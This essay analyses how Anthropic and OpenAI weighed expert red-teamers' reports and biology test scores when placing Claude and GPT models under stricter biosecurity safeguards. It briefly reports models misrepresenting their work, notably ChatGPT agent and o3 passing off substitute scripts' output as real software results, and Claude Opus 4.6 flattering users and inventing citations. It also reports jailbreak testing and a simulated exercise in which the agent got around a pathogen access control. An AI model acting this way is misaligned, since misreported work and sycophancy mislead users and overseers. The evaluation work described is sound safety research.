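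Testing a helpful-only version does not always reveal a model's full capability. On Task 1, the final versions, which had safety training, scored higher. Refusals did affect Task 2, where Anthropic had to use a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 for part of the work. The Task 2 scores are the highest across several snapshots, so the 0.72 may not come from the model that Anthropic released.

### The red-teamers' reports

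Deloitte's staff spent three days questioning helpful-only and standard versions of the models. They tried a range of scenarios to find where a model would help an attacker past an obstacle and where it would mislead the attacker.

They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the external red-teaming that the model's answers were more accurate and complete on some topics but still poor in other key areas.

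These findings are compatible because a model can remove one obstacle for an attacker and leave another in place. How much the remaining obstacle matters depends on whether the attacker could get past it another way, for example with help from a friend who has laboratory experience. Anthropic wrote that the errors would stop "many" actors, which implies that they would not stop all. It did not include this qualification for Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it wrote that critical errors would have prevented success. But it used the new wording for Sonnet 4 as well, so the change does not explain why it treated the two Claude 4 models differently.

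Anthropic's question was whether releasing Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Anthropic published only a summary of Deloitte's report on the model, and the summary does not directly answer that question. It describes "substantially increased risk" in parts of a process, which is not quite the same thing. Deloitte may well have answered yes, but readers can only infer this from the summary.

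The best-known expert testimony on Opus 4 came from Anthropic's external red-teaming partners. Anthropic wrote in its system card that "several" of them said the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before. In the activation report, Anthropic attributed the remark to "some" partners. It did not name them or say how many had disagreed or what the difference was.

The remark could still be important. Scores can show that a model is better than the last one, but experienced testers may notice that it has begun to do something new, such as correcting a plan that the user has misunderstood. That would be a good reason to distrust tests designed for weaker models. But the change is not described, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers meant something like this or were simply impressed. Anthropic cited the remark in support of activating ASL-3, so it presumably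 considered the difference worrying.

### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's commitment covered its next most advanced model, Opus 4, so the company still had to decide whether Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic says its testing focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It does not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 as an aim, which makes sense if the company already intended to apply ASL-3 protections to that model.

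The scores alone did not clear Sonnet 4. It scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both between the rule-out and rule-in lines, where Anthropic's method called for additional evaluation. Anthropic emphasised that the model was below the rule-in line, but ruling a capability out requires a score below the rule-out line. Sonnet 4 had also beaten the average specialist on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the activation report, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with these results.

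Other evidence made a stronger case for ASL-2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Its uplift ratio of 1.70 was far below 2.8 and only slightly above Claude Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. Deloitte's red-teamers found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4, and that it had not improved enough to increase harm.

Anthropic acknowledged that participants in the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, so the ratio of 1.70 may understate what the released model could do. It called the results initial and planned further analysis, but did not expect this to change the decision. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still gave the ratio as 1.70.

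A middle score did not trigger activation for later models either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.76 on Task 1 and remained under ASL-2. Anthropic therefore had considerable freedom in the middle zone to decide based on other evidence, some of it from red-teamers.

### The weight of the experts' reports

Anthropic's policy required protection in cases of doubt, and two results for Opus 4 were enough to require it even without the red-teamers' reports. One was a score of 0.83, which fell in Anthropic's own rule-in zone. The other was an uplift result that, by Anthropic's own account, did not rule out ASL-3. The reports were therefore corroborating evidence for the finding that Anthropic could not rule the threshold out.

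Expert judgments and test scores that came after Anthropic committed to launching Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 could not have informed that decision. Any reassurance they offered could have reversed it only by outweighing the company's wish to practise using the protections.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, emphasised the uplift trials when he explained the decision. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, reports him saying that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in them than both Google search and earlier models. Kaplan also said the company's modelling suggested that a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. He was careful not to claim that the model was definitely dangerous, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The article does not mention him citing the red-teamers'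 conversations, though an interview is weak evidence of what mattered inside the company.

The red-teamers arguably mattered more than the written rule implies. Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 3.7 despite a middle score, so it was willing to clear a model after an inconclusive test. It could have defended doing the same for Opus 4 by citing an uplift ratio within the acceptable range, a weapons knowledge score ten questions short of the pass mark, and a rule-in score on only one of two virology tasks. That defense would have been much harder to make after specialists had reported substantially more risk. This is speculation, since Anthropic has not published the discussions between its teams or the reasoning of the two officers who decided.

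The answer also depends on how much expert judgment is excluded. Without everything that Deloitte's specialists wrote, graded or helped to develop, the published evidence on Opus 4 would consist of the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the DNA test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded the average specialist on the Virology Capabilities Test and still remained under ASL-2, and Opus 4 did not reach Anthropic's threshold on LAB-Bench or the DNA test. The judgment of biosecurity specialists, including the judgment that went into the test scores, was therefore probably decisive for the finding that ASL-3 could not be ruled out, though the red-teamers' conversations probably were not.

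The red-teamers' opinion could have more influence on the decision about Sonnet 4 because the test evidence was weaker. The virology results meant that more evidence was needed, the uplift trial had used a weaker version of the model, and Anthropic distrusted the grading of the weapons knowledge test. Deloitte's reassurance partly made up for these weaknesses. It may have been decisive, because the policy required a convincing case that the model was far from the threshold. But the low uplift ratio might have been enough without it, in which case Deloitte's opinion only corroborated the test results.

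Nothing published indicates that Anthropic overrode its experts on either model. The critical errors that Deloitte found in Opus 4 could have supported a decision to stay at ASL-2, but they don't show that Deloitte recommended weaker protections. Other experts may have said something different. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Opus 4 before its release, and Anthropic consulted outside specialists on the final results, but it did not publish their conclusions. Ho and Berg, who thought the activation was largely justified, noted that one could call the decision process "rather opaque".

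### Anthropic's later position

When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2. In September 2025, Anthropic still described the activation as precautionary and said only the Opus 4 family had these protections. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its more advanced models posed. It did not know enough about likely attackers, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests measured only proxies for the dangerous work.

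By July 2026, Anthropic was treating a newer model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later risk report said the company's models "may" provide significant uplift to relevant attackers. Neither statement is a finding that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 in May 2025.

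After the launch, Anthropic nevertheless made the precaution a rule by requiring ASL-3 for every model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, which it judged by comparing scores on automated tests. It reserved the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 was still open. The February 2026 report also lists 2.8 as the "ASL-3 threshold" for the trial, although in 2025 this had been the upper limit of acceptable risk, with significant extra risk starting at 5. Anthropic did not repeat the trial or the ASL-3 red-teaming for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Instead, it reported the 2.53 ratio and Deloitte's findings from three days with Opus 4.

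## How OpenAI came to treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability

In July 2025 OpenAI faced much the same question as Anthropic had in May, but its framework had no rule for cases of doubt. ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released in April. It combines deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, with Operator, which controls a browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI did so, which it had not done for any earlier model.

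OpenAI wrote that an "incremental improvement" over its earlier models had informed the decision. It argued that those models were already close to the threshold and that small gains could together push a model past it. It did not say which tests or experts had revealed the improvement.

### Warnings before the designation

OpenAI had been predicting for months that its models would reach High capability in biology. In its April card for o3, it wrote that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, repeating a point from the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February. The Safety Advisory Group still placed o3 below High, but OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" and was investing more in safeguards. It had also found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a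 known threat. It considered that risk limited because experts already know a great deal, but thought it might be an early sign of what was coming.

On June 18, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, but gave no date. By then OpenAI had put early versions of the safeguards on o3, and a Board committee had reviewed the plan.

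OpenAI had therefore probably decided by June that it would soon designate some model as High capability. It is less clear whether it had already chosen ChatGPT agent. It published nothing like Anthropic's commitment to protect its next most advanced model whatever the tests found, and Heidecke's word "some" allowed for a successor that stayed below the High threshold. But the agent launched only 29 days after the warning, so OpenAI was very likely testing a version of it when it wrote the June post. The forecast may have partly described results the company already had.

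OpenAI's early work on safeguards also made it easier to take precautions, as Anthropic's had, regardless of expert opinion or test results on the new model.

Experts contributed to the forecast. OpenAI said it had consulted specialists in biosecurity and bioterrorism on its threat model and capability assessments, and it conceded that these assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. The experts may therefore have begun to influence the July decision well before any of them saw ChatGPT agent.

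OpenAI gave a similar warning about cybersecurity in December 2025. The company said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in that field, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This comes close to presuming that each new model is High, and goes further than OpenAI's June post on biology.

### The argument from small gains

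A developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never see a reason to act. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some capability scale, the current model is at 92, and each release adds 3. The third release crosses the threshold, although it improves no more than either of the first two. McCaslin and colleagues call this problem ratcheting. OpenAI responded by treating the accumulated gains as a reason for precaution, even though each "may appear minor".

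The argument is sound but limited, because nobody has such a scale and OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining distance.

The argument also doesn't establish which model should have been the first to count as High. It implies that some model in the series will cross the threshold and that waiting for a dramatic jump would be a mistake, but it could have justified the designation one release earlier or later. Some critics thought that o3 should already have counted as High. Something else must explain why OpenAI acted in July, whether a test result, the experts' reports, the agent's new abilities or the readiness of the safeguards.

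### The scores

OpenAI ran the same four biological tests on ChatGPT agent as on o3.

| Test | Expert line | ChatGPT agent | Change from earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with web access also above 20% |
| 350 virology questions | Average, 40% | Above | No gain |
| Protocol errors | Median, 42%; consensus, 54% | Below both | Best result so far |
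| Tacit knowledge | 80th percentile, 63%; consensus, 80% | Between the two | Some benefit from web access |

The agent and o3 fell on the same side of every expert baseline in these results. In April, OpenAI had already described the long-form questions as close to saturation.

The protocol test gives the clearest sign of the improvement OpenAI mentioned, but a model with web access may find an answer online instead of working it out. The unpublished tacit knowledge questions are less likely to have this problem. OpenAI's August card for GPT-5 listed o3 as still the best model on them, which suggests that the agent had not advanced there. To limit cheating on the protocol test, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to look for cheating and had people review whatever it flagged. The agent still held the top score on that test in August.

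OpenAI's threshold compares the model's help with the tools of 2021, which included search engines. An answer the model found online can be as useful to someone making a weapon as one it reasoned out, but retrieval is relevant to the threshold only if the model finds or combines material that a novice would not have managed to alone. The four tests were not designed to measure this, though some of the outside experts examined it directly.

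### The seven-expert survey

OpenAI invited seven people with professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each testing a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent. They gave it tasks that required it to act, such as operating biological design software or downloading genomes, and asked it questions about protocols, faults in experiments and specialist biology. In a survey afterwards, they scored how well the agent had completed the tasks, judged how much it would help users at different levels of skill, and compared it with other models and resources they knew.

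On the question-and-answer tasks, they rated the agent about as highly as a subject matter expert. They rated it lower on tasks that required it to act, perhaps because of incomplete responses and technical glitches. The lower rating sits slightly oddly with the High designation, since the ability to act was the main difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. Across the tasks they attempted, the average success score was about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10.

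The 7.7 is an average of the experts' opinions and does not mean that the agent completed 77% of its tasks. OpenAI did not publish how much the seven experts' ratings varied, how many tasks there were or how the experts chose them. It also did not publish a rating for o3 on the same tasks, so the 7.7 cannot show that the agent had improved on o3.

The experts' views on uplift bear more directly on the threshold. They thought the agent could greatly help some users, especially graduate students and researchers moving from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. It might reduce days of research to minutes. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology, would still need practical laboratory skills and critical judgment. The model also gave wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands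 of dollars.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The undergraduate fits this definition well but the graduate student fits it poorly, so the experts saw the largest gains among people more skilled than the novices the threshold covers. They added that the real danger was a resourceful novice willing to persist, but did not say how likely such a person would be to succeed.

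The seven specialists judged uplift by imagining how novices would fare with and without the agent. They did not watch any novices work. Specialists may be poor judges of this, because someone who has done a procedure for years can easily forget which parts were once hard. They could therefore overestimate a beginner or, if they remember their own failures well, underestimate one.

### SecureBio's assessment

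Eight members of SecureBio's AI group also worked with a helpful-only version of the agent. They concluded that it performed better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing many sources, and at roughly o3's level on others. They thought this improvement gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

Much of the testing used small sets of questions, which SecureBio entered by hand. It divided most of them into "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly at most three times in ten, and control questions, which o3 always answered correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones, as o3 would have. SecureBio also tried ten questions from each of two further tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology, but the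 agent's behaviour apparently changed during this work. It began to reply after a single short period of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds, instead of running long series of searches, and it scored below o3. Those lower scores probably reflect how the product was working that week more than the model's capability.

The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a very hard test of harmless questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous work. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend mainly on a thorough search of the literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

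This result is only suggestive because the comparison used just ten questions. If o3 had an independent 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about once in 20 attempts. The selection also favoured the agent, because SecureBio chose questions that suit a model built for searching and that o3 tends to fail. The gap therefore does not represent the test as a whole, on which o3 scored about 44%. The selection makes sense for SecureBio's purpose, which was to check whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not.

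The agent's results on longer tasks were mixed. It almost always got a perfect score on designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, but SecureBio later recorded a perfect score for a helpful-only o3 as well. In a simulated exercise on getting around a control on access to pathogens, the agent partly succeeded, avoiding an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On another task, it could not install the design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the software. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

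Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory work on dangerous human viruses, then red-teamed the agent for about 10 hours. They found that it gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. A user could also ask for more in one request, from background and experimental design to practical advice, while earlier models had needed the work split up. The virologists thought this made the route to harm clearer.

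The virologists' testimony is the most informative in the card because it explains what had changed. Tests that score one question at a time don't measure whether a model can handle a whole project in one session. Finding material that a beginner would miss could also count as help beyond the baseline of 2021 search engines. But the virologists described easier access and better organisation, and did not report that a novice could now complete the work.

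### Signature Science's probing

Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested the model against the Critical threshold, the level above High. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts devised scenarios to find out whether the model, before any safety measures, could help create novel threats. They rated none of the sessions as Critical. The model could bring together published work on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, with designing new ones that were both feasible and dangerous.

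The High threshold concerns known threats, so this finding does not show whether ChatGPT agent had reached it. The finding did matter for the Critical threshold above it. If Signature Science had rated sessions as Critical, OpenAI would have had to consider halting development, and there is no sign that OpenAI's own four tests could have settled whether the agent was Critical. The experts' opinion may therefore have carried more weight in the decision not to treat the agent as Critical than in the decision to treat it as High.

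### How much the testimony counted

The experts' judgment may well have been decisive. ChatGPT agent scored much the same as o3, which the Safety Advisory Group had placed below High three months earlier, but SecureBio's staff described abilities that o3 lacked. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, an article for Fortune, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the risk was "very real" on the basis of OpenAI's evaluations "and those of our experts". Barak added that an agent without safeguards could offer advice closer to that of a subject matter expert, which is very similar to what the seven-expert survey found.

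But Barak cited the company's evaluations as well as the experts, and he too said that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice. His posts do not show what the Safety Advisory Group relied on.

OpenAI's published reason fits the testimony less well. OpenAI described an increment that might look minor in isolation. If SecureBio's report of qualitatively new capabilities had driven the decision, OpenAI could have cited it as a change in kind. OpenAI listed the tests and expert assessments in one table without ranking them. It also did not say whether the experts reported before the group made its recommendation, so their views may have come afterwards.

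The content of the experts' reports supports the same conclusion. The experts reported that an undergraduate still needed practical skills and that the model made expensive mistakes. Under the threshold as written, their reports alone would justify concern, and perhaps precaution, but hardly a finding that the model had reached High. The designation therefore required a further reason, such as the view that the models were already about to reach that level or the belief that it was better to act early.

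The published evidence suggests that the experts played a corroborating role, though they may have determined the timing. Nothing suggests that OpenAI overrode them. Their doubts about novices could have supported leaving the agent below High, but no expert is on record as recommending that.

### Which red-teamers the press meant

VentureBeat, a technology news site, made the stronger claim that OpenAI classified the agent as High "in response to the red teamers' findings". It was referring mainly to 16 people from OpenAI's network of testers, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety.

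OpenAI reported the work of those 16 in its section on safeguards. They looked for jailbreaks in a version of the product that already had its safety training and early versions of the classifiers. Their results showed how well the defences held, and OpenAI was building those defences because it expected to need them. The results are therefore unlikely to be why OpenAI decided to treat the model as High capability.

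VentureBeat also merged several separate exercises. It reported that the 16 testers had 40 hours, but that figure was for testing done independently by FAR.AI, a research organisation that examined the safeguards. It credited the 16 testers with showing that the model could bring together published work on biological threats, which was Signature Science's finding.

The claim is closer to the truth if "red teamers" includes SecureBio's virologists, whose work OpenAI reported as part of its capability assessment. Even then, the card shows only that OpenAI had their findings among its evidence, not that the findings caused the designation.

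### The quizzes for novices

The same section on safeguards contains the only comparison of novices with and without the agent. OpenAI first tried the method on experienced red-teamers with no background in biosafety. It then hired contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, who spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent. Each took two 60-minute quizzes, one on a toxin and one on a bacterium, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They had the agent for one quiz, and only search engines and other ordinary resources for the other.

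| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | 3 points lower to 15 higher |
| Bacterium | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | 13 points lower to 11 higher |

The last column combines the margins of error that OpenAI published for each group. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations. Its tests of whether the effect was larger than that gave p-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium. Values so close to 1 are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, although the evidence for the toxin is borderline, and they do not rule out a moderate effect. The published averages imply an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation for the toxin, with a plausible range from slightly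 negative to about 0.7. OpenAI's later summary, that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", is true in the statistical sense but sounds more reassuring than the study justifies.

This result is compatible with the designation because the contractors used the ordinary product before its release, while the seven experts used a helpful-only version. If the agent declined to answer or kept its answers vague, the contractors' low scores would show that the safeguards worked, and OpenAI used them as evidence of that. The contractors also had no training in biology, so they were probably less capable than the novice in OpenAI's definition, and an hour is far less than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

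OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability without publishing any trial of what a novice could do with the unprotected model. In June it had mentioned plans for laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless tasks, but the system card contains no results from them. The capability assessment's only direct evidence about novices, the group the threshold concerns, was the experts' opinion.

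### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High capability. The designation applied to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI repeated almost word for word that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

In August, OpenAI gave a new reason for applying the safeguards to GPT-5. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that the company was acting "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might make the model more capable. It did not repeat its July suggestion that a series of small steps could have taken ChatGPT agent over the threshold.

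The scores alone did not require a designation. ChatGPT agent still did best on the test of protocol errors, and o3 on the test of tacit knowledge. On TroubleshootingBench, the newest and least contaminated test, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3.

SecureBio was the only outside group whose findings on biological capability OpenAI reported in that part of the card. Neither the seven-expert survey nor Signature Science's probing had a follow-up. SecureBio ran each of its tests ten times, which makes the comparison with o3 much more reliable than the July results, which came from questions entered by hand.

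| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

The two models performed about equally. A helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored no higher overall and notably lower on the pathogen test, at 42.9%, so removing the refusals did not reveal hidden ability. It was also close to a helpful-only o3 on longer tasks, scoring 0.825 against o3's 0.830 on a virology design task and 0.15 against 0.22 on automating a laboratory procedure. Experienced people also scored 0.22 on the laboratory task. SecureBio's red-teamers judged the two models broadly similar in capability.

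Other outsiders had access to the model, but their published findings give little evidence on whether it had reached High. Microsoft's red team tested for 18 kinds of harm, including help with CBRN weapons, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3, but that judgment concerns the model's behavior with its safety training in place. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both evaluated the model's biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI described the UK institute's work on the safeguards but did not give either body's conclusions on capability. OpenAI's account of the specialists who red-teamed GPT-5 for help with biological weapons is again under safeguards.

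The experts whose views OpenAI published found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, which had stayed below High, but OpenAI still designated GPT-5 High. SecureBio compared the models but offered no published opinion on the designation, so OpenAI cannot be said to have overruled the experts. Their testimony did not decide the matter, nor did it clearly support the designation. The better explanation is that OpenAI carried the precaution over from July. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, had written when the agent launched that the safeguards were now "an operational requirement" for it and for more capable models to come, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI also reused the agent's classifiers without retesting them and cited the agent's novice quizzes as evidence about GPT-5.

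The August decision on GPT-5 weakens the case that the experts were decisive for ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High even though SecureBio found nothing new in it, so a report of new capabilities was not necessary for the designation. The comparison is imperfect, because the first designation is the hardest to make and returning GPT-5 to a lower level would have needed its own justification.

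Later launches continued the practice. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI introduced the designation with the words "As we did for GPT-5.5".

### Google's early warning

Google reported similar uncertainty in 2025. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning, recorded an early warning for CBRN uplift. Under Google's safety framework, such an alert means that a model may be approaching a critical capability level, Google's term for a threshold, not that Google has found it to have reached one. OpenAI's framework had no such intermediate category, so OpenAI had to classify a model "on the cusp" as either High capability or below it.

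## How Anthropic ruled out the next threshold

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it also had to show that the model had not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4. Specialists' concerns could support ASL-3 just by leaving doubt about whether the model needed it, whereas their judgment on CBRN-4 gave Anthropic grounds for adding no further protection.

Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to substantially uplift "moderately-resourced state programs". It said a model might do this by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. It called this threat model preliminary. The acceleration criterion later caused difficulty because experts kept reporting acceleration.

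### One specialist, two days

For Opus 4, Anthropic had one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spend two days discussing the conception and design of biological weapons with several helpful-only snapshots of the model. The exercise had no fixed threshold, and the expert wrote a report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully help other experts develop novel biological threats.

The expert thought Opus 4 was unlikely to help them to a substantially concerning degree. The model gave some uplift "in at least one place" but was about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 "did not represent an overall advance in model capabilities".

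The ASL-4 expert's comparison is surprising because, in the same system card, red-teaming partners said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. The two findings may be compatible. Deloitte's staff, for instance, looked at how far the model could help someone acquire a weapon, while the ASL-4 expert looked at whether it could help professionals invent one. A model that had become much better at explaining established methods could seem much improved to Deloitte but not to the ASL-4 expert. However, Anthropic did not discuss the contrast, and one person's comparison of two models depends heavily on which questions that person asks.

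A single reviewer can also miss things that a group would catch. If a quarter of qualified experts would find something seriously worrying in two days with a model, one expert would miss it 75% of the time, while twelve experts working independently would all miss it about 3% of the time.

Anthropic had two automated tests for the same threshold. The creative biology test had no agreed pass mark and gave Anthropic only weak reassurance. The six computational biology tasks were more useful because every model scored clearly below the lower bound on four of them. But leaked answers made some of the high scores hard to trust.

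The four low scores probably supported the verdict most, because a weapons programme would gain little from a model that cannot reliably carry out the analyses the programme needs. The expert's opinion extended the conclusion to the earlier stages of choosing and planning a weapon, where the tests provided little evidence. That opinion was probably corroborating, though it was the only evidence that addressed the threshold directly.

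### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the end of the automated tests

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic added an ASL-4 virology uplift trial and red-teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), alongside its own expert red-teaming. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, keeping the model at ASL-3 was a "non-trivial decision", and Anthropic was already prioritizing preparation for ASL-4 in CBRN.

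Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Anthropic wrote that its automated benchmarks for ASL-4 were by then largely saturated. Opus 4.6 was the first model to exceed the lower bound on all six computational tasks. It also beat the human experts on BioMysteryBench, a test of ordinary computational biology. On the creative biology test, it scored 60.3%, up from 52.4% for Opus 4.5. Biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on a subset of the questions in a preliminary baseline.

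None of this showed that the model had reached CBRN-4, but it was not enough to rule that out. Anthropic said it relied primarily on uplift trials and expert red-teaming to do so.

#### The virology trial

Participants with doctoral-level expertise had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which included 18 possible critical failures.

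| Model the group used | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results improved with the time people had rather than with newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the differences, so the trial cannot show whether Opus 4.6 was more or less helpful than Opus 4.5. The comparison between people with and without Opus 4.6 is sounder because both groups had three days. The people with the model had significantly fewer critical failures.

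Anthropic also lowered the threshold for Opus 4.6. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 failures, a quarter of the total, as an important signal of increasing capability. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it reduced this to 1.8, a tenth of the total. Fewer failures mean more help from the model, so the new threshold is harder to reach. Opus 4.6 had 6.6 failures, well above both thresholds, so the change did not determine its verdict. The change does make the models appear further from the threshold, since Opus 4.5 was 1.1 failures above the old one and is 3.8 above the new one.

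Anthropic's reason was that 1.8 better represents the obstacles people face in physically carrying out a complex protocol. That seems right for a threshold meant to mark the capability, since a protocol with four critical failures would presumably not work. But the old figure was useful as an early warning, and Anthropic could have kept it as one.

#### The creative biology trial

Another trial tested whether the model could raise good molecular biologists to the level of world-class ones. Twenty people with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some used the model and the others had only the internet. The criterion Anthropic registered in advance required the group with the model to do significantly better and at least some participants to succeed fully.

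People with access to the model scored about twice as high as the control group. Several expert graders, including former government personnel, assessed each report, and they did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. The graders' opinion therefore kept the doubled scores from counting as a warning.

Anthropic also noted that people did not do significantly better with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. This is weak reassurance, because such a small trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. With ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

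#### The panel

More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers, red-teamed Opus 4.6. They considered the process from the first idea to dissemination. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could act as a domain expert in specialised fields, and whether it gave meaningful uplift to people seeking to cause large-scale biological harm.

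The experts generally agreed that the model made research faster and broader. It was good at summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but it could not consistently offer insights beyond the published science. It also flattered its users, invented citations, and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. Anthropic combined these findings with quantitative risk modelling and estimated that the uplift was below the ASL-4 threshold, but gave no expert ratings or figures from the modelling.

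CAISI and other US government partners also had a week to examine whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biologists in a national security context. Anthropic described the exercise but did not publish the findings.

Expert judgment was decisive in ruling out the next threshold for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic still had to make the case for safety and could no longer do so with automated tests. The remaining evidence was the panel's testimony, a trial that depended on expert graders, and a virology trial that used a rubric from Deloitte and a threshold Anthropic had changed after consulting experts. The panel's conversations alone may not have been decisive, because the virology trial would have supported the same verdict even under the old threshold. Anthropic warned that the margin for ruling out the threshold in future was narrowing.

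### Mowshowitz's criticism of the process

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz of the blog thezvi agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3, but objected to how the company had reached that conclusion. He thought that the formal tests no longer revealed much, so Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", and that the system for making the decision had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse. In his next post, he wrote that the process was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. He called the biology results "a bit suspicious", but his strongest reaction ("Yikes") was to a different threshold, for the automation of AI research.

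Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this was unlikely even with three months of better tools, three thought it was likely with that work, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic then contacted those last five, noting that several had given other answers inconsistent with their view. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's ability on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16.

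Anthropic described no similar follow-up with the other 11. Some of them may also have had too strict a threshold in mind, and nobody would have found out. Checking only the answers that would require more protection tends to shift the overall result toward less protection, even if each correction is fair. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with the biologists, but it had to turn a dozen nuanced opinions into a single verdict, and it has not published how it did so.

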